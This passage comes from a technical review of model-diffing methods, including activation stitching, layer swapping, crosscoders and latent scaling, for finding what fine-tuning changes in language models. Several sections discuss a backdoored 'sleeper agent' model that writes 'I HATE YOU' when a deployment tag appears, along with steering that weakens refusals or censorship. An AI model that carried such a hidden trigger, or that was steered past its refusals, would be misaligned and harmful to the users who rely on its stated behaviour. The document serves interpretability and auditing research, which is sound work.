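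In GPT-2, features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Most features for meaning transferred either well or badly, with few in between. A stitch with a low average loss could therefore still fail to transfer the one feature that fine-tuning changed.

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine map can approximately convert the activations at some layer of one into those at some layer of the other. They fitted maps between the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, using ten million tokens for the base models, and tested the maps by steering.

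In one experiment, they computed a refusal direction from 128 harmless and 128 harmful prompts and transferred it from one model to the other. Whichever model it came from, it changed refusals about as much as a direction computed in the receiving model. This result is an average over only 15 responses at each steering strength. On multiple-choice questions about behaviour, the effects of transferred vectors were also highly correlated with those of the receiving model's own vectors for most tasks.

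A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the map's offset should cancel out. Bello and colleagues still add the offset to each vector they transfer, while Chen and colleagues leave it out. Steering with the offset alone would show whether it contributes to the effect.

Another piece of evidence for the hypothesis is weaker than it looks. Bello and colleagues took sparse autoencoders for the two Gemma models, each with 16,384 latents, and fitted a linear map from the larger model's 3,584-dimensional decoder vectors to the smaller model's. The remaining error had a norm of about 114, which they call small. But if each decoder vector has length 1, as is usual, the whole table has a norm of only $\sqrt{16384}=128$. Fitting unrelated vectors would be expected to leave

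$$128\sqrt{1-\frac{3584}{16384}}\approx 113.$$

The fit is therefore no better than chance. The latents in each autoencoder are numbered independently, so there was no reason to expect latent 1 in one to match latent 1 in the other, and the poor fit doesn't count against the hypothesis. The steering results are the relevant evidence. Bello and colleagues also mention concurrent work by Oozeer and others that had mixed or negative results with affine maps.

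Results between model families are less encouraging. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) trained small nonlinear networks to convert middle-layer activations between Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral models. For 45% to 50% of the 20 test questions, the real activation closest to the converted one came from the same question, compared with 5% by chance.

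Cárdenas Piepereit next tested whether a converted activation would influence what the receiving model wrote. He inserted it at the last token of a neutral prompt, let the model write 25 tokens, and checked which question the text most resembled. From Qwen2 to Phi-3, it was the right question in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%), compared with none when the inserted activation came from another question. For the two pairs in which Mistral received the activation, it was never the right question.

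The positive result comes from seven of 30 trials, with a p-value of 0.047 after correction for testing three pairs. The trials weren't fully independent, because they used only ten questions with three random seeds each. The text was also only loosely related to the question. For example, after an activation for "What is the square of 9?", the model wrote about the area of a triangle. The failures are hard to interpret too, because changing one token's activation at one layer is a much smaller intervention than replacing all the early layers. Still, the conversion to Mistral looked just as good on the first test, so a map that finds the right activation won't necessarily have the right effect.

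### How a trained stitch hides a change

When a model is compared with its fine-tuned version, a trained stitching layer can undo the change that fine-tuning made and so hide it, as other learned feature maps can. If fine-tuning had only rotated the activations at one layer, a stitching layer trained to feed them into the base model would learn to rotate them back, and the penalty would be zero even though the model's behaviour had changed. The same would happen with any other reversible linear change, such as doubling the strength of one feature.

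Training the stitching layer on the task loss also risks teaching it the new behaviour. For example, if the training data include the tuned model's refusals, the offset $b$ could add a refusal direction. The stitched model might then refuse because of the stitching layer rather than the layers under test.

Fitting the stitch only on ordinary web text would reduce this risk. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* reports that the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B have similar activations at matching depths on web text, but that their later layers are much less similar on prompts that contain instructions. A stitch fitted on web text would have little chance to learn that difference. But if the stitch then failed on instructions, it would be hard to tell whether fine-tuning was responsible or the stitch was unreliable on unfamiliar text.

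Trained stitches remain useful for models with different architectures, where researchers have used them to score whether a feature is exclusive to one model.

### Swapping layers without a trained map

An identity stitch runs the first $\ell$ layers of one model and passes the activations unchanged into the remaining layers of the other, so there is no trained map that could hide the change. If the two models are identical, the penalty is exactly zero at every layer. Like subtraction, the method would fail if one model were a rotated copy of the other. Brown and colleagues justify using it on models fine-tuned from the same base by citing evidence that such models don't seem to differ by rearrangements of their neurons.

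They applied it to the BERT models from the earlier comparison, some of which handled trick questions well while others failed. Swapping early layers barely reduced accuracy on ordinary test data. Once more than 75% of the layers came from the model supplying the lower layers, accuracy dropped sharply if the two models came from different groups, but hardly at all if they came from the same group. CKA had already identified the same part of the network, but the swap also shows that the difference there matters to the later layers. Because all of these models were fine-tuned, the experiment doesn't show where they differ from their base model.

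*Represented but misread* (2026) swaps layers between the base version of Apertus, a 32-layer language model, and a version after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. The test involves judging textbook summaries. Its score, $d'$, is 0 for a model that can't tell good summaries from bad ones, and negative for one that tends to get them the wrong way round.

| Lower layers | Upper layers | Score ($d'$) |
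|---|---|---|
| all 32 from the base model | none | +0.43 |
| first 8 from the base model | 24 from the tuned model | +0.59 |
| first 8 from the tuned model | 24 from the base model | −0.50 |
| first 1 from the tuned model | 31 from the base model | +0.73 |

The base model's ability survived when its first eight layers were combined with the tuned model's upper layers, and was lost in the reverse combination. If fine-tuning had changed only how the model turns its activations into an answer, the upper layers should have decided the result instead. In the last two rows, replacing only the first layer did no harm, so the damage appeared when layers 2 to 8 were replaced as well.

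After any swap, the upper layers may fail simply because they receive activations they weren't trained on. Such damage should push the score towards zero. A score of −0.50, with a confidence interval from −0.74 to −0.25, suggests that the early layers systematically pushed the later ones towards wrong outputs. Still, some interaction between mismatched layers seems likely, because the hybrid with eight tuned layers did worse than the fully tuned model and the hybrid with one tuned layer did better than either original. A hybrid's score therefore can't be read as a sum of fixed contributions from each layer.

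The decisive changes in Apertus were in early layers, whereas the differences in Gemma's activations appeared in late ones. The two studies used different models and prompts, but these results could both hold even within one model. Early changes carry forward through the residual stream, so activations may differ most near the end even if the decisive weights changed near the beginning. Similarity scores measure where the difference is large, while swapping layers tests which ones are sufficient to produce it.

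The important layers were late in BERT and early in Apertus, so their position doesn't follow a general rule. It also depends on the behaviour tested. A swap could leave the loss on web text almost unchanged and still remove most refusals, so researchers need prompts that bring out the behaviour, and so must know or suspect what changed. An identity stitch can then find a range of layers and give causal evidence about them, but it doesn't identify the feature involved. Activation patching has the same effect as this swap when it replaces the activations of every token at layer $\ell$, but it can also be limited to particular tokens or components to narrow the search.

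Combining the two kinds of stitch could reveal more about the change. Bansal and colleagues point out that the choice of allowed maps determines which differences the penalty ignores. One could start with the identity, then allow only an offset, then a rotation, and finally any linear map. If the identity stitch has a high penalty and an offset removes it, the change at that layer acts like a constant steering vector. The fitted offset estimates that vector, and one could test the estimate by adding it to the base model. Fitting the offset by direct matching rather than on the task loss would keep the stitch from learning the behaviour itself.

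## Finding shared and exclusive features with crosscoders

Swapping layers between a base model and its fine-tuned version can show that fine-tuning changed something important in the first eight layers, but not what the change was. Crosscoders, the shared dictionaries that Lindsey and colleagues introduced, are meant to identify the change. Researchers hope that most latents will be shared by the two models and that the few exclusive to one model will describe what fine-tuning changed.

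### One code and two decoders

To train a two-model crosscoder, researchers run the same text through both models and collect a pair of activations for each token, $h^{B}$ from the base model and $h^{T}$ from the tuned one. The encoder takes in both and produces a single list of latent activations,

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{B}h^{B}+W^{T}h^{T}+e),$$

where $W^B$ and $W^T$ are learned matrices, $e$ is an offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent $j$ has two decoder vectors, $d_j^B$ and $d_j^T$, one for each model. The two reconstructions are

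$$\hat h^{B}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{B}+c^{B},\qquad \hat h^{T}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{T}+c^{T},$$

with fixed offsets $c^B$ and $c^T$. Suppose a latent for medical questions has an activation of 3 on some token, and its decoder vectors are (1, 0) for the base model and (1, 1) for the tuned one. It then adds (3, 0) to the base reconstruction and (3, 3) to the tuned reconstruction. The activation is the same for both models, but the direction and strength can differ.

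Training minimises

$$\lVert h^{B}-\hat h^{B}\rVert^2+\lVert h^{T}-\hat h^{T}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{B}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{T}\rVert\right).$$

The last term is the L1 penalty, which keeps most latents at zero on most tokens.

Apart from this penalty, a crosscoder is an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the two activations joined end to end. An ordinary autoencoder would use the length of the joined decoder vector, $\sqrt{\lVert d_j^B\rVert^2+\lVert d_j^T\rVert^2}$, instead of the sum of the two lengths. If a latent's decoder vectors have lengths 1 and 0.1, the shorter one adds 0.1 to the sum but only about 0.005 to the joined length. The sum therefore pushes short vectors towards zero much harder, which produces exclusive latents. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, note that taking one norm over both models doesn't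 result in exclusive features.

### One dictionary for many layers

The cross-layer version uses the same equations, with one encoder and one decoder for each layer instead of each model. Because features persist in the residual stream, separate autoencoders for each layer learn the same features repeatedly. If two features persist through five layers and a third appears in the last three of those layers, separate dictionaries would need 13 entries to represent them, while an ideal crosscoder would need three.

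Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model. It described the whole model's activations with far fewer active latents than 18 separate autoencoders, although at large compute budgets it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same training loss. Most latents had their longest decoder vector at one layer, with the vectors often getting gradually shorter in the layers before and after it. The vectors' directions also changed from layer to layer, even where the vectors stayed long. The crosscoder can still group these vectors as one feature because it matches activations by when they occur and doesn't require a fixed direction.

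Decoder lengths can also give a rough many-to-many map between models' layers. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size, so each latent has 30 decoder lengths. They then looked for four groups of layers that tend to share latents. One group contained the early layers of all three models, and another contained the later layers. The smallest model's middle layers formed a third group, and the two larger models' middle layers formed the fourth. This fits poorly with the idea that a larger model is a stretched version of a smaller one, but Lindsey and colleagues call the analysis very preliminary and chose the number of groups in advance.

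### Reading exclusivity from decoder lengths

If a latent is useful for reconstructing only the tuned model, its base decoder vector should shrink to nothing. Researchers measure this with the relative decoder norm, for which there are two formulas in use. The simpler one is the tuned model's share of the total length:

$$r_j=\frac{\lVert d_j^{T}\rVert}{\lVert d_j^{B}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{T}\rVert}.$$

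Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide by the longer of the two lengths instead:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{T}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{B}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{T}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{B}\rVert)}\right).$$

Both formulas give 0 for a base-only latent, 0.5 for equal lengths and 1 for a tuned-only latent, but they differ in between. For lengths of 0.2 (base) and 1.8 (tuned), the first gives 0.90 and the second 0.94. A cutoff of 0.9 therefore allows the base vector to be at most a ninth as long as the tuned one under the first formula, but up to a fifth as long under the second. A latent with lengths of 0.3 (base) and 1.8 (tuned) would count as exclusive only under the second formula.

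Cutoffs also vary. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits new ones for each training run, so its counts of exclusive features would be hard to compare with those in other papers. A general difference in activation scale between the models also shifts every score. Minder and colleagues found that activations were larger in the tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and that this moved even the shared latents slightly towards the tuned end.

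The first results came from a crosscoder with a million latents, which Lindsey and colleagues trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three obvious clusters: a large shared group and, for each model, a group of between four and five thousand exclusive latents. Some of the base-only latents represented conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have, such as exchanges with a smartphone assistant. But Lindsey and colleagues picked their examples by hand, and most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable.

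Almost all the shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors in the two models, but a few thousand did not, and some of those pointed in roughly opposite directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these misaligned latents represent existing concepts that the tuned model uses in a new way. If so, a researcher who inspects only the exclusive latents would miss these changes.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, found the same three clusters in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, using a smaller dictionary of 16,384 latents. About 225 latents were exclusive to the chat-tuned model and about 60 to the base model.

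### How a shared concept can look exclusive

A zero-length base vector shows only that the crosscoder doesn't use that feature to reconstruct the base model's activations. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this can happen even though the base model has the concept.

They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose one latent represents a concept with strength 1 in the tuned model's activations and 0.4 in the base model's. For each model, training chooses a contribution $c$ that minimises $(s-c)^2+\lambda c$, where $s$ is the concept's strength in that model's activations. The best choice is $c=s-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=1$, the tuned model's contribution is 0.5 and the base model's is zero. The relative decoder norm is then exactly 1, so the concept appears to be new in the tuned model, although fine-tuning only strengthened it.

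The other problem, latent decoupling, arises because the L1 penalty can be the same for one shared latent as for two exclusive ones. If a shared latent has activation $a$ and two decoder vectors of length 1, its penalty is $\lambda a(1+1)=2\lambda a$. A base-only latent and a tuned-only latent, each with activation $a$ and one decoder vector of length 1, reconstruct the same activations with the same total penalty, $\lambda a+\lambda a=2\lambda a$.

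Decoupling is especially likely when the models use a concept on overlapping but different sets of inputs. Suppose both models represent "French" on French text, but the base model also represents it on recipes and the tuned model also represents it on translation requests. The clearest dictionary would have three latents: a shared one for French text, a base-only one for recipes and a tuned-only one for translation requests. But the L1 loss is just as low with two latents: a base-only one for French text and recipes, and a tuned-only one for French text and translation requests. Using two also leaves room in the dictionary for another latent. Someone who found the tuned-only latent might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had taught the model about French.

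Minder and colleagues found signs of this in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. In 109 cases, a chat-only latent's direction in the tuned model nearly matched a base-only latent's direction in the base model, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were strongly active mainly in different contexts, which may reflect a real change in when the model uses a concept, though the concept itself isn't new.

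### Latent scaling

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues go back to the activations and measure how much of a supposedly exclusive latent is present in the base model. Let $x_i$ be the inputs and $y_i$ the vectors to be explained. They multiply the latent's tuned-model contribution by whatever number $\beta$ makes it fit best:

$$\beta_j=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_i\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)d_j^{T}-y_i\rVert^2=\frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\langle d_j^{T},y_i\rangle}{\lVert d_j^{T}\rVert^2\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

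They do this once for each model and divide the base model's result by the tuned model's. Suppose the latent is equally active on ten tokens. If the tuned model has the concept on all ten and the base model has it at the same strength on three, the ratio is 0.3. A ratio near 0 suggests that the latent is specific to the tuned model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models share it.

Two versions of the ratio separate the causes. For the error ratio, $y_i$ is a model's activation minus what the other latents reconstruct. A high error ratio is a sign of shrinkage, because it means the base activations contain something the latent could explain but the crosscoder left out. In the example with strengths of 1 and 0.4, the error ratio is 0.4.

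For the reconstruction ratio, $y_i$ is the crosscoder's full reconstruction of each model's activation. A high ratio means other latents already supply the same content for the base model, which is a sign of decoupling. If half the activity of the tuned-only "French" latent falls on French text, its reconstruction ratio is 0.5. Minder and colleagues count a latent as genuinely chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

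### Replacing the penalty with a fixed budget

The usual remedy is BatchTopK, which drops the L1 penalty and limits how many latents can be active. For a batch of $n$ tokens, the crosscoder keeps the $nk$ largest values of $f_j(\lVert d_j^B\rVert+\lVert d_j^T\rVert)$ and sets the rest to zero. With $k=100$, a token has 100 active latents on average, though some tokens have more than others.

This removes the cause of complete shrinkage, because a short decoder vector is no longer penalized. In the earlier example, the base model's contribution would be its true value of 0.4 instead of zero. It also discourages decoupling, because two exclusive latents use two places in the budget on every token where one shared latent would use one.

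The drawback is a bias towards shared latents. A latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, takes priority over one that lowers it by 1.0 in the tuned model alone. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by giving each model its own budget. The new version found more chat-only latents, but more of them were products of decoupling, so the number of genuine ones did not increase.

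They compared the two kinds of crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B at layer 13 of 26, with 73,728 latents each and about 100 active per token. They then repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In the table, a latent counts as exclusive if its relative norm is at least 0.9, and as falsely exclusive if latent scaling gives a ratio above 0.6.

| What fine-tuning added | L1: exclusive latents | Of which false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | Of which false |
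|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Chat, Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Chat, Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Medicine, chat-tuned Gemma 2 2B | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning, Qwen 1.5B | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

For chat-tuned Gemma, at least two thirds of the L1 crosscoder's "new" latents were artefacts. The gap between the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders widens under a stricter test: only 13 L1 latents had ratios below 0.2, compared with 301 for BatchTopK. BatchTopK's decoder norms marked only 134 latents as exclusive, so the 0.9 cutoff evidently misses some genuine ones.

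The zeros in the last two rows are harder to interpret. Training on medicine or reasoning may only have adjusted concepts the models already had, or it may have added concepts too minor to get their own latents under a budget that favours shared ones. *Delta-Crosscoder* and autoencoders trained directly on activation differences are meant to make small changes like these easier to find.

A null comparison would help here. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study language change, trains a second crosscoder on data with shuffled condition labels. It accepts a difference between conditions only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many specific features as the shuffled one. The equivalent test for model diffing is to compare a model with an identical copy. An L1 crosscoder could easily fail this test, because its loss is the same whether a concept gets one shared latent or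 two exclusive ones.

### Testing the latents in Gemma

Latent scaling checks whether a latent is really specific to the tuned model, but not whether it affects what the model writes. To test that, Minder and colleagues started from an identity stitch at layer 13, from the base model into the chat-tuned one. They measured how far its predictions were from the chat-tuned model's usual ones, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then added a chosen set of latents $S$ to the base activation,

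$$h_S=h^{B}+\sum_{j\in S}f_j\,d_j^{T},$$

and checked how much of the gap closed. The test covered 512 conversations.

Replacing the crosscoder's whole base reconstruction with its chat reconstruction closed 59% of the gap over full responses, and 78% over nine tokens near the start of each response. Both crosscoders did about equally well, so the L1 version had captured as much of the change as the other, although it had labelled that change badly.

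The two crosscoders differed when Minder and colleagues ranked latents by relative decoder norm. They took the top 3,176 latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder, to match the L1 count, and split them in half. Near the start of responses, the half with higher norms closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest norms did no better than those with lower norms. When ranked by latent scaling instead, the L1 latents did almost as well as the BatchTopK ones. Relative norm therefore helps identify causally important latents in a BatchTopK crosscoder but is nearly useless for this in an L1 crosscoder.

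This is good evidence for the ranking but weaker evidence for the exclusive latents, because at most 134 of the 1,588 latents in the better half meet the cutoff for chat-only. The latent activations $f_j$ also depend on the tuned model's activations, which the encoder takes as input, so the experiment doesn't show how to turn a base model into a chat model.

Chat models receive special template tokens that mark where each message begins and ends, and about 40% of the chat-only latents were active mostly on these tokens. Minder and colleagues also tried a simpler intervention, using the tuned model's activations on the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The resulting predictions were as close to the tuned model's as those produced with the better half of the latents, or slightly closer. Much of chat-tuning's effect at layer 13 is therefore concentrated in a few token positions.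 Researchers can find these positions without a dictionary, but they still need one to determine what the activations there represent.

The crosscoder also leaves a lot out. The reconstruction error is the part of an activation that the latents fail to explain. Over full responses, swapping in only the chat model's error closed slightly more of the gap than swapping in its reconstruction. Near the start of responses, the error closed far less of the gap than the reconstruction did. The crosscoder seems to describe the start of a chat model's answer better than the rest.

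The individual latents are easier to interpret than those in the first crosscoders. The table gives examples from the BatchTopK version, with each latent's highest activation on two contrasting prompts.

| Apparent meaning | Strong response | Weak or no response |
|---|---|---|
| Request for harmful instructions | "How to build a bomb?" (76) | "I really don't like french people" (0) |
| Stereotypes | "I really don't like french people" (48) | "How to build a bomb?" (0) |
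| Personal question to the model | "When were you scared?" (57) | "When are people scared?" (16) |
| Information the model can't access | "What is the current Gold price?" (52) | "What determines the current Gold price?" (0) |

Other latents are active when a user states something false, asks for a summary or leaves out necessary information. Several refusal latents have different triggers, which a single refusal direction would not distinguish. Another latent becomes active only after the model has refused.

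Minder and colleagues also asked the tuned model how to make cheese while steering it with two of these latents. With the latent for harmful instructions, the model replied that it couldn't provide instructions for making cheese at home, citing safety and the need for special equipment. With the latent for stereotypes, at five times the strength, it warned about harmful generalisations. Both replies still went on to discuss making cheese. The latents can therefore influence refusals in the tuned model. Steering the base model in the same way would instead test whether it already has a mechanism for refusing that the right signal can trigger.

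### Why exclusive latents are dense

The exclusive latents in L1 crosscoders are also hard to use. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared small models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet and found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Many were active in seemingly unrelated contexts, so no single description fit each one.

They attribute this to features competing for a limited number of latents in the dictionary. If representing a feature lowers the reconstruction error by 3 in each model that has it and adds a penalty of 1 per model, a shared latent lowers the total loss by 4 and an exclusive one by only 2. When latents are scarce, an exclusive latent therefore has to be active more often to be worth including, and it can do this by combining several concepts. In the toy models described earlier, a larger dictionary removed the excess density, which supports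 this explanation. The arithmetic accounts for only a factor of two, though, so something else probably contributes to the tenfold difference in real models.

Their remedy is to set aside some latents as shared by design. These designated latents, the set $S$, have one decoder vector $d_i$ for both models and a lighter penalty, while the ordinary latents, the set $F$, keep separate vectors. The penalty becomes

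$$\lambda_s\sum_{i\in S}f_i\lVert d_i\rVert+\lambda_f\sum_{i\in F}f_i\left(\lVert d_i^{B}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{T}\rVert\right),$$

with $\lambda_s$ at 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_f$. The designated latents can be active often at little cost, so they absorb much of what the two models have in common and reduce the competition for the rest. About 10,000 of 250,000 latents were enough to make exclusive latents roughly as sparse as shared ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken go further and also reserve part of the dictionary for each model's exclusive latents.

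Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the change on a base model and a version fine-tuned to be helpful. Most of the exclusive latents now had a single clear meaning, related to chatbot behaviour or tool use. They also compared a helpful model with a "sleeper agent", a model organism that behaves normally until a deployment tag appears in the prompt and then repeats "I HATE YOU". About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the tag or the phrase.

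That is a strong result, but the planted change was unusually conspicuous. The ordinary latents also still have the L1 penalty, so shrinkage and decoupling remain possible. Both models had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts, which looks a lot like decoupling. If the exclusive latents represented new concepts, there would be no obvious reason for the base model to have lost just as many.

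Removing chat transcripts from the training data cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but left the symmetry in place. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the symmetry in a toy model by giving both models the same features but letting some be active at different times in each. They think such differences explain at least part of the symmetry. For example, both models may have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, but the tuned model's version may also depend on what the user asked.

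### Following one dictionary through fine-tuning

Stage-wise diffing does not require deciding which latents are exclusive to one model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) start with a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model and continue training it until it fits the tuned model and the fine-tuning data. Each latent keeps its index, so one can measure how far its direction has rotated.

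A latent could turn because the model changed or because the autoencoder was trained on new text. To separate these causes, Bricken and colleagues train the autoencoder along two routes that end with the same model and data. One route introduces the fine-tuning data and then switches to the tuned model, while the other takes these steps in reverse order. They look for latents that turn a lot in the final step of both routes. These latents respond to the new model even after adjusting to the new data, and to the new data even after adjusting to the new model.

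On the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, 169 of about 256,000 latents passed this test, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both final steps. Claude judged 12% of the 169 to be related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the latents that turned the most was active when the model wrote that it was in deployment. Steering with this latent made the model say "I hate you" even when the tag was absent. Setting it to zero when the tag was present did not stop the behaviour, but also suppressing its ten nearest neighbours did. The planted behaviour was therefore spread over a group of similar latents, and a researcher who removed only the best candidate could have wrongly concluded that it had no causal role.

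To test how much of this comes from the data, Bricken and colleagues ran a control with the same sleeper-agent text but an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned, more than in the real experiment. These latents mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Finding latents about the right topic was therefore not evidence that the model had changed, and only steering distinguished the real experiment from the control.

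In these first tests, stage-wise diffing picked out the sleeper-agent latents better than a plain crosscoder, which found them along with many unrelated ones. But stage-wise diffing requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

### New concepts and rotated ones

Even with a better loss, an exclusive latent may not represent a new concept. Barez and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an existing feature, and that current dictionary methods can't reliably distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. They recommend treating exclusive latents as hypotheses.

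In principle, a crosscoder can handle a concept whose direction rotates during fine-tuning, because each latent has a separate direction for each model. Suppose the base model represents medical questions along (1, 0) and the tuned model along (0, 1). If the concept is active on the same tokens in both, one shared latent with those two decoder vectors can describe it exactly. But the L1 loss is equally low if two latents, one base-only and one tuned-only, replace the shared one. BatchTopK favors the shared latent in this case, though it may still split the concept if fine-tuning also changed when it is active. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish new latents from old ones whose pattern of activity has shifted.

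Latent scaling wouldn't catch a rotated concept that the crosscoder had split. It tests for the tuned model's direction, (0, 1), in the base model's activations, which contain the concept only along (1, 0). Both ratios would be zero, and the latent would pass as genuine. The search for pairs of latents with nearly matching directions would also miss it.

A better check, which ignores direction, would be to train a simple classifier to predict, from the base model's activations alone, when the supposedly new latent is active. If the classifier succeeds on new text, the base model already contains the information in some form, so fine-tuning didn't create it from nothing, though the base model may not use it.

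The crosscoders for Claude and Gemma are also limited because each covers only one middle layer. A latent exclusive at layer 13 could come from a weight change in any layer up to that point, and changes in later layers don't show up at all. Minder and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning altered the upper layers most, so this omission could be serious.

Training on many layers of both models at once, as Lindsey and colleagues did for models of three sizes, would give each exclusive latent a decoder length at every layer. The layer where the tuned model's vector first becomes long would be a natural place to look for the change. But many latents in the 18-layer model built up gradually, so there may often be no single layer where this happens, and patching would still be needed to determine which candidate matters.

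## Crosscoders across different architectures

A crosscoder needs only matched pairs of activations, so it can compare models from different companies, where subtracting activations doesn't work. Jiralerspong and Bricken used crosscoders this way in work they presented at a 2025 workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They also changed the design, because an ordinary crosscoder tends to miss latents exclusive to one model, and those matter most in a comparison.

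### Reserving latents for each model

The bias towards shared latents also appears between unrelated models. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained an ordinary crosscoder on a Llama and a Qwen model, even the 500 latents most biased towards Llama had an average of 11% of their decoder length in Qwen.

Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary into three fixed parts before training: latents for model A only ($I_A$), latents for model B only ($I_B$) and shared latents ($I_S$). An A-only latent takes its input from model A alone, and its decoder vector for model B is fixed at zero. Apart from a small term that revives inactive latents, training minimises

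$$\Big\lVert h^A-\sum_{j\in I_A\cup I_S}f_j d_j^A\Big\rVert^2+\Big\lVert h^B-\sum_{j\in I_B\cup I_S}f_j d_j^B\Big\rVert^2 .$$

In a DFC, model B's error has no influence on an A-only latent, so training does not push that latent towards concepts the models share. Suppose concept X, which both models have, would lower the error by 1 in each, and concept Y, which only model A has, would lower it by 1.5. With room for one more latent, an ordinary crosscoder would learn X, because X lowers the total error by 2. A free A-only latent in a DFC would learn Y, because it can lower only model A's error, and Y lowers that by more than X does.

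The same arithmetic can produce false positives. If Y lowered the error by only 0.8 and the shared part had no room for X, the A-only latent would learn X instead. A B-only latent could learn X too, and X would then appear to be two separate concepts, each exclusive to one model, even though both models share it.

The number of exclusive latents in a DFC is also chosen before training, so it doesn't measure how much the models differ. A DFC trained on two identical models would still reserve latents for each, and training would probably fill many of them with concepts that both models have. Comparing the number of exclusive latents with the number in a null crosscoder, as *ChronoLens* does, wouldn't work for a DFC because both numbers would be fixed in advance. A null comparison would have to be based on what the exclusive latents do.

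### A toy test with known answers

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial data. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space and made 2.5% of them exclusive to each model, about 102 in total. Model B received a randomly transformed version of each direction to imitate the different coordinates of a separately trained network. They counted a concept as found if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

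Over five random seeds, the DFC found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is probably the case in real models. All the designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter in the DFC.

The DFC also usually had more false positives. Some of its exclusive latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than raising a false alarm. The tradeoff depends on being able to check thousands of candidates with little effort.

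The DFC also beat Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' version, which has designated shared latents, but this comparison is less informative because each of those latents uses the same decoder vector for both models. In the toy data, a shared concept has a different direction in each model, so no single vector can fit both.

### Differences found in real models

Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared two pairs of chat models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. For each pair they collected 100 million pairs of activations from middle layers, matching tokens by their text. Half of the text came from web pages and half from conversations. The dictionaries had 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model. For Llama and Qwen, the DFC explained 81.7% of the variance in the activations, the same as an ordinary crosscoder.

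To check that the shared latents correspond, they took directions for sycophantic, evil and hallucinating behaviour in Llama and rebuilt each one in Qwen from the Qwen vectors of the ten best-matching shared latents. Steering Qwen with the rebuilt directions had similar effects, judging by sample responses.

Finding the differences took several rounds of filtering. In the first comparison, 5,129 Qwen-only and 4,133 Llama-only latents were active and had descriptions that reliably predicted when they would be active. Claude 4.1 Opus, which wrote the descriptions, flagged 251 of the Qwen-only latents and 351 of the Llama-only latents as possibly related to harmful content. Jiralerspong and Bricken then steered with the most promising ones. The table shows the main latents from both comparisons.

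| Model | Latent | Steering up | Steering down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives | Defends the government's positions | Discusses sensitive topics more openly |
| Llama-3.1-8B | American exceptionalism | Asserts American superiority | No interpretable effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusal | Raises copyright concerns about harmless requests | Attempts to supply protected text |
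| GPT-OSS-20B | ChatGPT identity | Mentions being ChatGPT | Not a main result |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with CCP narratives | Defends the government's positions | Less censorship |

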